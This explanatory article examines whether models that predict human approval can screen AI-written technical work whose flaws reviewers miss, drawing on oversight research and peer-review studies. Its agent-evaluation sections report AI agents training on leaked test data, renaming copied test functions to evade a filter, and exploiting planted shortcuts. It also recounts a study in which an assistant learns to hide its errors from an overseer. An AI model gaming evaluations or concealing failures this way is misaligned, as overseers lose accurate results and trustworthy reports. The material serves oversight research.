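# Predicted human approval of technical work that humans cannot evaluate

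## Approval predictors and the technical work they would screen

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely people are to approve a piece of work. Developers train it on past human decisions about similar work. Interest in such models comes from the automation of research and development, where AI systems write programs, design models and run experiments faster than people can check the results. A predictor could screen that output quickly and leave the difficult cases to people. The main objection is that a model trained on human decisions may also approve work with subtle defects that people would have missed.

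Here, an artifact is a piece of technical work submitted for review, such as a program, model design, experiment or research paper. A verdict is a reviewer's decision to approve or reject it. Ground truth is whether the artifact is sound, regardless of the verdict. A hidden flaw is a defect that the reviewers whose verdicts the model predicts would rarely or never notice.

### Drexler's proposal

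*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes an early and detailed case for modelling human approval. Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing circuits or searching for better training methods. Earlier writers had often pictured a single agent that rewrites itself to become more capable. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI systems can take over a growing share of it. Better tools then speed up the next round of research, and no system needs to modify itself.

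Drexler distinguished three roles for people in this process. Participants work inside the research loop and may slow it down. Guides set objectives and assess results, and monitors watch for trouble and step in. He thought guidance and monitoring could happen outside the loop, so oversight need not slow the research much.

Drexler proposed models of approval as one way to extend human oversight. Following a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he proposed training them on written and filmed records of how people react to what others do, such as news, fiction, court records and moral philosophy. He also wanted volunteers to invent hard cases that would fool the model, and to train it on those. The resulting model would supply "commonsense defaults and constraints" for plans and actions. In engineering design, where an AI system generates and scores many candidates, the model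 would include standard useful features by default and drop options with predictable effects that people would strongly dislike. If the model predicted that people would be concerned but could not predict whether they would approve, the system would ask them. Discussing biomedical research, Drexler added that models of human concerns could "focus scarce human attention" on the parts of a complex plan that need it.

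Drexler's idea was to predict human approval of actions and events, which he treated as separate from predicting the events themselves. Such a model could flag a medical research plan that involves kidnapping test subjects, but it has no obvious way to tell whether the plan's statistics are right. For faults of that sort, he looked to other AI systems that would criticise, test and monitor the work. Using predicted approval to screen technical work therefore goes beyond his idea. The model would be trained on specialists' verdicts on technical work instead of humanity's opinions about conduct, and it would predict whether people would judge the work sound instead of whether they would want it.

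### How developers would train and use a predictor

The first step is to collect artifacts and their verdicts. Software projects keep suitable records from code review, in which a colleague inspects each proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the main program. The comments and decision stay on file. Journals and conferences keep similar records for papers.

Next the developer fits a model to the probability of approval. For each artifact *x* with verdict *y* (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), the model outputs a probability *p(x)*. Training adjusts the model to make the following penalty, summed over all the artifacts, as small as possible:

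−[ *y* log *p(x)* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p(x)*) ]

The penalty is small when the model gave a high probability to the verdict the reviewer reached. If seven in ten reviewers approve artifacts of a certain kind, predicting 0.7 for that kind gives the lowest expected penalty. A well-trained predictor therefore estimates the approval rate rather than the chance that the artifact is sound, because the formula does not include ground truth.

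The developer then sets two thresholds for predicted approval. Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 artifacts a week and reviewers have time for 100. The developer might start by accepting everything above 0.95 and rejecting everything below 0.2, then adjust both thresholds until about 100 artifacts fall between them. Reviewers judge those, and the developer adds their verdicts to the training data.

This arrangement directs human attention to artifacts on which reviewers would disagree. Nearly every reviewer would approve an artifact with a hidden flaw, so the predictor correctly predicts approval and the artifact passes without human review. A developer can send reviewers a random sample of the passed artifacts, but they would seldom notice such a flaw either.

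The ceiling of a predictor is the highest rate of flaw detection it can reach given the verdicts it learns from. It depends a good deal on how reviewers go wrong. If one reviewer misses a flaw that nine others catch, the model can learn from the nine. Shared errors, which are mistakes that many reviewers or models make on the same artifacts, are harder to correct because pooling the verdicts does not remove them.

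### A pipeline that leaks its test data

Suppose an AI agent is asked to make a small language model better at programming problems. The agent designs a training pipeline, a chain of programs that gathers practice problems from public datasets, cleans them, trains the model on them and measures the result on a standard test. It reports that test accuracy rose from 40% to 52%. The code runs without errors and deletes any practice problem identical to a test problem. But one of the datasets contains reworded test problems, which the deletion step misses. The model trains on these, and its gain disappears on fresh problems. Researchers call the presence of test problems in training data, even in reworded form, leakage or contamination.

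Real agents have built pipelines much like this one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an untuned language model, a target test and ten hours on one graphics processor, and told them not to train on test data. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the "train" portion of a public dataset, which actually contained the evaluation data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval, a standard coding test. Rank and colleagues considered this indirect route harder to detect than outright copying. In another run, the same model copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, which would defeat a filter that searches for the original names. Newer models have since replaced both, but data can still leak in the same ways.

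A data leak looks like an improvement in the reported results. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three small prediction tasks. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can score well by looking up a user's known values, which doesn't work for new users. Seven agents exploited the shortcuts in 57% of runs. On the task scored by accuracy, runs that exploited a shortcut scored a median of 25 percentage points lower on hidden data than on the public test, compared with half a point in the other runs. A reviewer with only the public score could not have seen this gap. The AI judges that decided which runs had exploited a shortcut could see the hidden scores, so the gap shows the size of the effect but does not independently confirm their decisions.

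The hidden data in that experiment is an outcome-based check, meaning a test, measurement or proof whose result does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the artifact.

### Four reasons why people cannot evaluate an artifact

The most ordinary reason is lack of time. A reviewer with a free day could trace every dataset in the leaking pipeline to its origin and find the reworded problems, but she may have only twenty minutes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 41% said they felt pressure to go faster at least that often. A shortage of time is also the easiest to correct for in the training data, because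 the predictor's developer can pay for slow, careful reviews of a sample and train the predictor on those.

Some reviewers have time to check the work but lack the skill. Someone who has never encountered contamination through a derived dataset will see the deletion step and feel reassured. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. One developer they interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but introduced a fault in the way people nearly always view their mail, which the team noticed only after the code had gone in. Experts could give better verdicts here too, if enough of them exist and will do the work.

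Missing information is a separate problem, because more time and skill may not help. A reviewer who has the code and the score but no record of the datasets' origin cannot check where they came from. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 24% said that at least half the time the author of a change could not explain or justify it. 49% thought this had become more common since the arrival of AI tools, and 26% thought it had become rarer. The written descriptions of changes seem to have improved, since 47% said that descriptions lacked needed context less often than before and 20% said more often. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) reports on a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries and uses the term "reviewability debt" for the rationale, validation and ownership that AI-written changes often lack and that reviewers must then reconstruct. A predictor that receives the same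 incomplete file as the reviewer has the same problem.

Finally, an artifact may rest on arguments that no human can follow, even after long, expert study. The agent might argue that its dataset's overlap with the test is harmless, using a statistical argument built on concepts that people do not have. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, raise this possibility in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* for research by AI systems far more capable than people, but give no present-day case. If it happens, the developer will have no careful or expert verdicts to collect, and predicted approval will have least to offer.

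Bowkis and colleagues worry most about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks do not, but many are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment of it is also systematically flawed. Their example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of another. The leaking pipeline raises both crisp and fuzzy questions. A search could settle whether test problems got into the training data. Whether the agent's method deserves another year of funding is much fuzzier, and a reviewer who has accepted the false 12-point gain will probably answer it wrongly.

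Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly judge work that is too hard or too long for them to judge unaided. Most of these methods break a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about an artifact until the dispute narrows to a single point that a human judge can settle. An assisted verdict is one a reviewer gives after help from AI critics, debaters or answers to sub-questions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because some of the smaller questions will still call for judgment and nobody has a good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

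### Who reviews AI-written code in 2026

In software, AI systems already produce more than people can comfortably read. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI tools began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. AI had helped 82% of respondents with reviewing, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the heaviest loads were the most likely to adopt it.

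*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, though people may have looked at some of these without leaving a record. AI systems alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agent pull requests received some review, compared with 65% of the human ones. But people were the sole reviewers for 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones.

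These records would also supply the training data for an approval predictor, but they need sorting first, because a predictor trained on every decision in them would mostly predict the approval of other AI systems. Even the human comments vary in how much they reveal about human judgment. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, and their category of human review includes remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

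Surveys of companies suggest more human involvement, but firms with a commercial interest paid for some of them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it joins the main program, while 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. In an older survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 48% said they always verify AI-written code before committing it. Sonar asked about developers' own checks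 at an earlier stage, so the 48% and 82% figures can both be true.

Organisations disagree about whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review, and the Debian project, whose guidelines require it for every change. CodeRabbit's policy falls between the two. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review can no longer skip review until their record of defects improves. This policy sorts changes by their likely damage and the engineer's history, whereas an approval predictor would sort them by what a reviewer would probably decide.

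## The argument that a predictor is no better than its judges

The objection that a predictor learns its judges' blind spots has four steps:

1. Reviewers approve some artifacts that contain real flaws.
2. Training rewards a predictor for matching the reviewers' verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right.
3. A perfect predictor therefore passes the flaws that reviewers pass.
4. If developers or AI agents choose work for its predicted approval, they will tend to choose work whose flaws reviewers do not notice.

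Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. They write that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so training agents directly on human feedback will not be enough. An approval predictor is trained on the same feedback, so it has the same weakness.

### Where the argument could fail

Reviewers might realistically catch every flaw that matters in work they can check completely, such as a short program with an exact specification. For most other work, the open questions are how many flaws they miss and whether different reviewers miss the same ones. Experiments with planted defects can measure both.

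Missed flaws may also come to light later. Bowkis and colleagues note that science often recovers from poor collective judgment because later experiments expose the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Such correction can take decades, and it works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A predictor trained on physicists' verdicts from 1880 would probably have predicted lower approval for any paper that did without the aether.

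AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers have no practice spotting. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

A developer could instead change what the training rewards by relabelling an approved software change as a rejection if a defect is discovered later, sometimes after months. The model would then learn partly from ground truth and could recognise flaws that the original reviewers missed. But it would no longer be purely an approval predictor, and it would improve only on the kinds of flaw that somebody eventually found. In the case of the leaking pipeline, somebody would have to try the trained model on fresh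 problems before the flaw could be found.

Reviewers' imperfection does not imply that the predictor is equally imperfect. A reviewer gives one verdict, while the predictor estimates what share of reviewers would approve an artifact, and the developer decides how high that share must be. If the threshold is strict enough, the screen can reject artifacts that most reviewers would pass. The predictor may also outperform its reviewers by not reproducing their scattered mistakes.

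Choosing work by its score can do harm when the highest-scoring work is not the best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI system learns to do whatever people rate highly. The paper assumes that people see only part of what the system does. In one example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software while a person watches a log. The assistant can attempt the second installation with its error messages switched off. If the log shows nothing about that installation, the person cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the errors. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she assumes the assistant harmlessly skipped it and prefers that to a visible error, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

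Lang and colleagues proved that when the best-rated behaviour is not the best behaviour, it must lead people to overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, or produce worse results so that people underestimate them less, or both. They illustrate the second case with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing the past week's work. The adviser learns more about the student's efforts, but they have no time left to plan what comes next. The proof assumes that training has found the best-rated behaviour possible. A developer who only discards the lowest-scoring artifacts, from agents that never see the scores, applies much weaker pressure towards high ratings.

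### The argument in numbers

Let *s(x)* be the probability that artifact *x* is sound, given everything it contains. Reviewers can make two kinds of error. They reject the artifact with probability *r(x)* if it is sound, and they approve it with probability *m(x)* if it is flawed. The probability of approval, which the predictor estimates, is then:

*p(x)* = (1 − *r(x)*) *s(x)* + *m(x)* (1 − *s(x)*)

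Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived this formula for models that learn from partly wrong labels. They also rearranged it to get back from the labels to the truth:

*s(x)* = (*p(x)* − *m(x)*) / (1 − *r(x)* − *m(x)*)

This works only if the two error rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the first formula reduces to *p(x)* = *m(x)*, and the approval rate is the same whether the artifact is sound or flawed.

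Suppose that 5% of reviewers reject a typical sound artifact, perhaps because they dislike its style. One flaw raises the share who reject to 20%. Another is a hidden flaw that no reviewer sees, so the share stays at 5%. A perfect predictor gives these scores:

| Artifact | Reviewers who reject it | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 0.95 | Passes | Passes |
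| Has a flaw that some reviewers see | 20% | 0.80 | Passes | Fails |
| Has a flaw that no reviewer sees | 5% | 0.95 | Passes | Passes |

For the flaw that some reviewers see, the error rates are 0.05 and 0.80, which add up to 0.85, so the verdicts still contain some information about the truth. For the hidden flaw, the rates are 0.05 and 0.95, which add up to 1, so any threshold that stops the artifact with the hidden flaw also stops the sound one.

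A threshold of 0.5 accepts an artifact when most reviewers would approve it, so it gives the right answer for every artifact only if most reviewers do. Here four in five reviewers miss the partly visible flaw, but a perfect predictor with the stricter threshold stops every artifact that has it. The claim is therefore false if "no better than its judges" means no better than a typical reviewer.

The gain can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 artifacts, 850 are sound, 100 have the partly visible flaw and 50 have the hidden one. If one randomly chosen reviewer judges each artifact, about 935 pass and 14% of those are flawed. With a perfect predictor and a threshold of 0.9, 900 pass and under 6% are flawed. But those 900 include all 50 artifacts with the hidden flaw. The remaining flaws are therefore all ones that reviewers cannot see, even though no agent has tried to please the predictor.

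The training penalty explains why the model learns about one flaw and not the other. If a tenth of all artifacts have the partly visible flaw and the rest are sound, a model that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting 0.935 for everything. Its average penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 0.241. Recognising the flaw can lower this to about 0.229, a reduction of only 5%, but a model can learn to do this given enough verdicts. Learning to recognise a flaw that no reviewer sees would not lower the penalty.

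A predictor with more information than the reviewers has the same problem. In the setting Lang and colleagues analyse, the AI system sees everything that happens and the person sees only the log. Even with unlimited data, the learned score for an event is the value the person would expect after seeing the log. Two events that produce the same log therefore get the same score, however different they are. A developer could give the predictor the full history of every dataset in the leaking pipeline, but training it on the verdicts of reviewers who never saw that history would still not teach it to mark the leak down.

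In practice, the threshold is hard to set. A score of 0.80 could mean that a fifth of reviewers found a real flaw, or that they distrusted a sound but unfamiliar method. If a sound artifact that uses an unfamiliar method scores 0.75, any threshold that admits it will also admit a flawed artifact that scores 0.80. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know the truth about at least some artifacts, which verdicts alone do not provide.

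Menon and colleagues give conditions under which sound work will still rank above flawed work. Roughly, reviewers' errors must be most common on borderline cases and rarer on clear ones. Their experiments simulated an annotator who mostly confuses handwritten sixes and sevens that look alike. With about 30% of the training labels wrong, their learning algorithm still classified 96% of new digits correctly. Subtle flaws in technical work need not follow this pattern. The leaking pipeline is a clear case of a false result, but reviewers would confidently approve it.

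Recent evidence suggests that consistent errors pass from judge to model much more readily than scattered ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using other language models as judges. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, one model refused 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. In a related experiment, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, out of 750 training questions. The refusal rate was 5% when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges made the same errors.

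Mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

These models were learning to answer questions, not to predict verdicts. Their judges were not human, and the errors that spread were rejections of correct answers, whereas a hidden flaw leads to approval of faulty work. Still, the cause would apply to an approval predictor too. A model can carry an error over to new cases only if it can recognise which cases the error applies to. "Former states" and "pipelines that delete exact copies of test problems" are both recognisable groups. If reviewers always find that deletion step reassuring, a predictor can easily learn to predict higher approval for pipelines that include it.

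### Plans built on concepts that the supervisor lacks

A learned copy of a supervisor can fail to recognise good work as well as approve bad work, especially if the developer places it inside the agent, where it rates ideas as the agent generates them. This placement is practical because an agent may consider millions of partial plans, far too many for people to read. It also lets the copy reject a plan to deceive the supervisor before the agent acts, even if the plan would have won the real supervisor's approval afterwards.

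The drawback is that the agent now depends much more on what the supervisor knows. A human supervisor outside the agent can wait for a finished device and see whether it works, but the copy has to rate the idea before anything is built. Suppose an agent designing a training method considers a mathematical structure that nobody has described before. The supervisor would not understand the proposal, so an accurate copy of her cannot rate it on its merits. The copy might give every such idea a low score, which would keep the agent within what people already understand, or a high score, which would no longer screen out bad ideas.

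If the supervisor would reject nine in ten unintelligible plans regardless of quality, she rejects good ones with probability 0.9 and approves bad ones with probability 0.1. These error rates again add up to 1, so her verdicts contain no information about which of these plans are good, and a more accurate model of her would not help.

The objection is weaker for finished artifacts, which come with results and explanations. People also learn new concepts, but a predictor trained on their old verdicts does not, so the developer would have to collect new verdicts. People also don't always need to follow the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues compare humans in a late stage of automated research to a funding body assessing the results of a grant. A funder who doesn't understand a new battery's chemistry can still judge whether it lasts twice as long, but only with accurate information about how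 long it lasts.

### Predicting consequences and predicting approval of them

The strongest reply to the argument is that an approval model should not have to find the flaws. This reply rests on Drexler's distinction between predicting events and predicting whether people would approve of them. An approval model could miss a plan's unforeseen consequences and still predict that people would object to what the plan was meant to do.

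The two tasks fit together in a simple formula. Let *c* stand for a possible consequence of accepting artifact *x*, described in terms that reviewers understand. The probability of approval by people who know the consequence is the sum, over all possible consequences, of:

P(approve | *c*) × P(*c* | *x*)

The first factor depends on what people want, and the second on how the world works. A developer can train a separate system to estimate the second from tests and experience, without using anyone's approval. The system that looks for flaws then need not miss a flaw just because a reviewer did. The reply is therefore that the argument wrongly assumes a predictor must learn everything from verdicts on artifacts.

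Reviewers who saw only the leaking pipeline's code and reported gain would mostly approve it, but nearly all of them would reject it if someone told them about the leak. They already have the right standards, and a model that predicts their reactions to stated consequences would reflect those standards, but someone or something would still have to find the leak.

Suppose 96% of reviewers approve the pipeline as submitted. Under the thresholds in the earlier example, it passes without human review. Suppose also that a separate system compares the datasets with the test and estimates a 30% chance of a leak. If 2% of informed reviewers would approve a leaking pipeline and 96% a clean one, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.96, or about 0.68. That is low enough to send the pipeline to a person, along with the reason for suspicion. Nearly all the useful information came from the system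 that compared the datasets. The approval model added that people object to leaks, which the developer could have written down as a rule.

An approval model adds more when the consequences are known and people have to weigh them, as when a change would make a program faster but harder to maintain. How well a model can weigh them depends on the task. Drexler thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also warned that giving people what they think they want can still produce bad outcomes.

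The descriptions of consequences need to be accurate, and an agent that gains from approval has a reason to slant them. Drexler discusses a similar problem with AI advisers. An adviser trained to bring about a result will also learn to get its advice accepted, if necessary by playing down the risks. He suggests training it to give advice that would work well if the client accepted it, so that it gains nothing by influencing the client's choice. For the same reason, developers should reward a system for forecasting an artifact's consequences accurately, and never for approval. Drexler expected that competition might still favour systems with appealing messages.

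Some questions do not divide neatly into facts and reactions, such as whether an experiment on one model reveals much about the safety of another. If the forecasting system states as fact that it reveals little, the system has already made the disputed judgment. If it reports only the details of the two models, the reviewer still has to make a judgment that people often get wrong. Drexler's distinction answers the argument well where a test can establish the consequences, as with the leak, but it helps much less with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

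### Actual, informed and reflective approval

The reply also changes which kind of approval the model predicts. Actual approval is the verdict reviewers give on an artifact as they receive it, in the time they have. Informed approval is the verdict they would give if someone told them the relevant facts, including any flaws. Reflective approval is the verdict they would reach if they could think for as long as they needed, learn more, and correct their own mistakes.

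Reviewers of the leaking pipeline would give actual approval but not informed approval. Whether they would give reflective approval depends on whether they can trace the datasets, because more thought cannot replace missing records. When a reviewer has all the facts but struggles to know what to conclude from them, only reflection can improve the verdict.

Code repositories and journals already contain records of actual approval. To collect informed approval, the developer would need to show reviewers what tests or later failures revealed and ask them to judge again. Inferring it from ordinary verdicts, by correcting for what the reviewers could not see, would take less work, but Lang and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. In their installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. The person's choices therefore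 reveal only the average value she places on the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Even with unlimited data on her choices and an exact model of her beliefs, a learning algorithm cannot rule out that she likes having errors hidden from her.

Correcting for what people can see may still be worthwhile. Lang and colleagues tried it in four small simulations where ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour. Training with the correction found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. But the correction needs a model of what each reviewer believes, which would be hard to get for real technical work. Asking people who have been told the facts is simpler, provided that someone has found the facts and reports the unfavourable ones.

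Nobody can record reflective approval directly, because it is the verdict people would reach under conditions that never fully occur. It is still the target of some of the proposals that Drexler drew on. He suggested that approval models could support the "approval-directed agents" of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which take whichever action they expect an overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. The overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to choose the best action given that knowledge, so she doesn't have to foresee everything that will happen. Christiano hoped that people could keep up by using earlier AI systems to help them judge later ones. But if neither the agent nor the overseer knows that a dataset contains reworded test problems, she will approve the pipeline however carefully she thinks about what they do know.

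A developer can pay experts to review a sample of artifacts slowly and carefully, and these reviews come closest to reflective approval. A predictor trained on them could learn to predict lower approval for pipelines like the leaking one, but it would also learn any mistakes the experts still made.

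## What human and model reviewers catch and miss

### Errors planted in medical papers

Reviewers approve some work that contains real flaws. Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper, sending it out for review and counting the errors each reviewer reports. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes such a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Every reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the trial. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper.

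On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. The error they found most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it. If half of all reviewers noticed it in the first paper, the average reviewer found only about a quarter of the other eight errors. Reviewers had particular trouble with errors about the study's context.

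Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the papers. Finding errors presumably led some reviewers to recommend rejection, but reviewers who already disliked a paper may also have looked harder for errors.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who attended a workshop, reviewers who worked through a self-taught package and a control group. After training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later there was no evidence of a benefit. The training did not change how long reviewers spent on a paper, so the trial does not show whether slower reviews would find more errors.

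Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. Those averages come from a single trial with 418 reviewers. It is probably the *BMJ* trial again, since between 418 and 522 reviewers took part in each of that trial's three rounds, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of academic publishing.

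The reviewers' verdicts were better than their lists of errors. In the round after training, 76% of the control group recommended rejecting the paper, although they had found only about two of its nine major errors. A reviewer needs just one serious objection to reject a paper, so a predictor trained on these verdicts would learn to expect rejection for papers this bad. An artifact with a single flaw gives reviewers far fewer chances to find a reason to object. If 30% of them notice the flaw, the other 70% cannot object to it. Even with nine major errors in the paper, 24% of the control group did not recommend rejection. The first step of the argument is clearly true for work with a single flaw.

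### Flaws that only some reviewers notice

Reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in the first *BMJ* paper. A perfect predictor with a strict threshold can stop an artifact even if only 29% of reviewers notice its flaws, so a low detection rate does not by itself mean that the predictor can stop only a few flawed artifacts.

A real predictor has to learn this from a limited number of verdicts, and it needs far more of them when fewer reviewers notice the flaw. Suppose again that 5% of reviewers reject any sound artifact, and that a reviewer who notices a flaw always rejects. A flaw that 29% notice lowers approval from 95% to about 67%. With 14 verdicts on artifacts with the flaw and 14 on artifacts without it, the expected difference in approval is twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a real difference from chance. A flaw that 3% notice lowers approval only to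 about 92%, and passing the same test takes about 600 verdicts of each kind. Unless the developer has very many examples, the predictor will treat such a flaw much as it treats one that nobody notices.

Some reviewers also find more than others. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors each reviewer found in the first *BMJ* paper. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding a given error, and finding one error did not make finding another more likely, the standard deviation would be at most about 1.4. The extra variation suggests that reviewers differed in skill or effort.

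Reviewers of the same paper often raise different points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The reviews were split into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each one was correct, mattered and came with enough evidence. On average, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another raised about the same paper. By a separate measure, pairs of human reviewers overlapped by only 3.1%.

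Final decisions also vary a good deal. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. This disagreement makes a single verdict unreliable, but a predictor with enough verdicts can average much of it out.

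Averaging does not help when most reviewers lean the same way. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from an association of science editors, summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers from two orthopaedics journals. The researchers wrote two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. They also gave its identical methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. In the leaking pipeline example, the false 12-point gain could make reviewers less inclined to look for the leak. A predictor could also learn to expect higher approval for any artifact that reports a large gain.

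Trials with planted errors are also limited because researchers can only plant errors they know about. The *BMJ* trial measures how often reviewers miss errors that other experts recognise, but it does not estimate how many flaws no expert would recognise.

Software projects have far more review records than journals do. These records show what reviewers comment on, but not what share of defects they catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites classic studies in which roughly 75% of code-review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, rather than faults in what the program does. It also cites research that found no comments at all on 64.7% of pull requests. An approval without comments could follow an hour of careful reading or no reading at all, and a predictor's training data would usually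 look the same in both cases.

### What AI reviewers find in papers and code

AI reviewers did well on the papers from *Nature* and related journals. Kim and colleagues gave each paper to agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The other two models scored about the same as the top-rated humans. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

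Review length may explain some of this. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms each. The AI reviews averaged 4.2, compared with 8.8 in the human reviews. A reviewer who gives only the four or five strongest points will tend to have a better average score than one who also mentions minor ones. Because the scores measure the average quality of criticisms, a reviewer with a lower score may still have found more of a paper's flaws.

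Human reviewers raised nothing similar to about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms. Many of the AI reviewers' advantages come from access to files that people seldom have time to open. Of the submissions, 74% included source code, and the median submission had 18 code files.

One paper in the study presented a method for simulating how molecules move. A human reviewer wanted a comparison with another common simulation method and asked whether the authors would recommend combining theirs with more accurate calculations. These comments required knowledge of the field and of what would make the method useful. An AI reviewer read the code for the method's central equation, which uses a table of numbers that grows as the simulation adds new molecular shapes. If two shapes are very similar, a standard solver may be unable to handle the table. The AI reviewer pointed out that the code didn't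 check for this before passing the table to the solver, and reported that a small test of the problem made the program fail.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human reviewers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the range of views. A predictor trained mostly on AI-written verdicts would have the same problem, because its training set would contain fewer independent opinions than verdicts.

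AI tools also find many of the problems in ordinary source code, though estimates vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which individual tools found 20–32% of the known concerns and four tools together found 41.5%. On another, the strongest tool scored 73–77%. The two benchmarks use different code and scoring, so the gap between their results does not measure progress.

### Where AI reviewers go wrong

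Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms of the papers from *Nature* and related journals came from three weaknesses. The AI reviewers did not know the methods that researchers in a subfield normally use, lost track of material in long papers with many supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues. Kim and colleagues found 13 other recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share.

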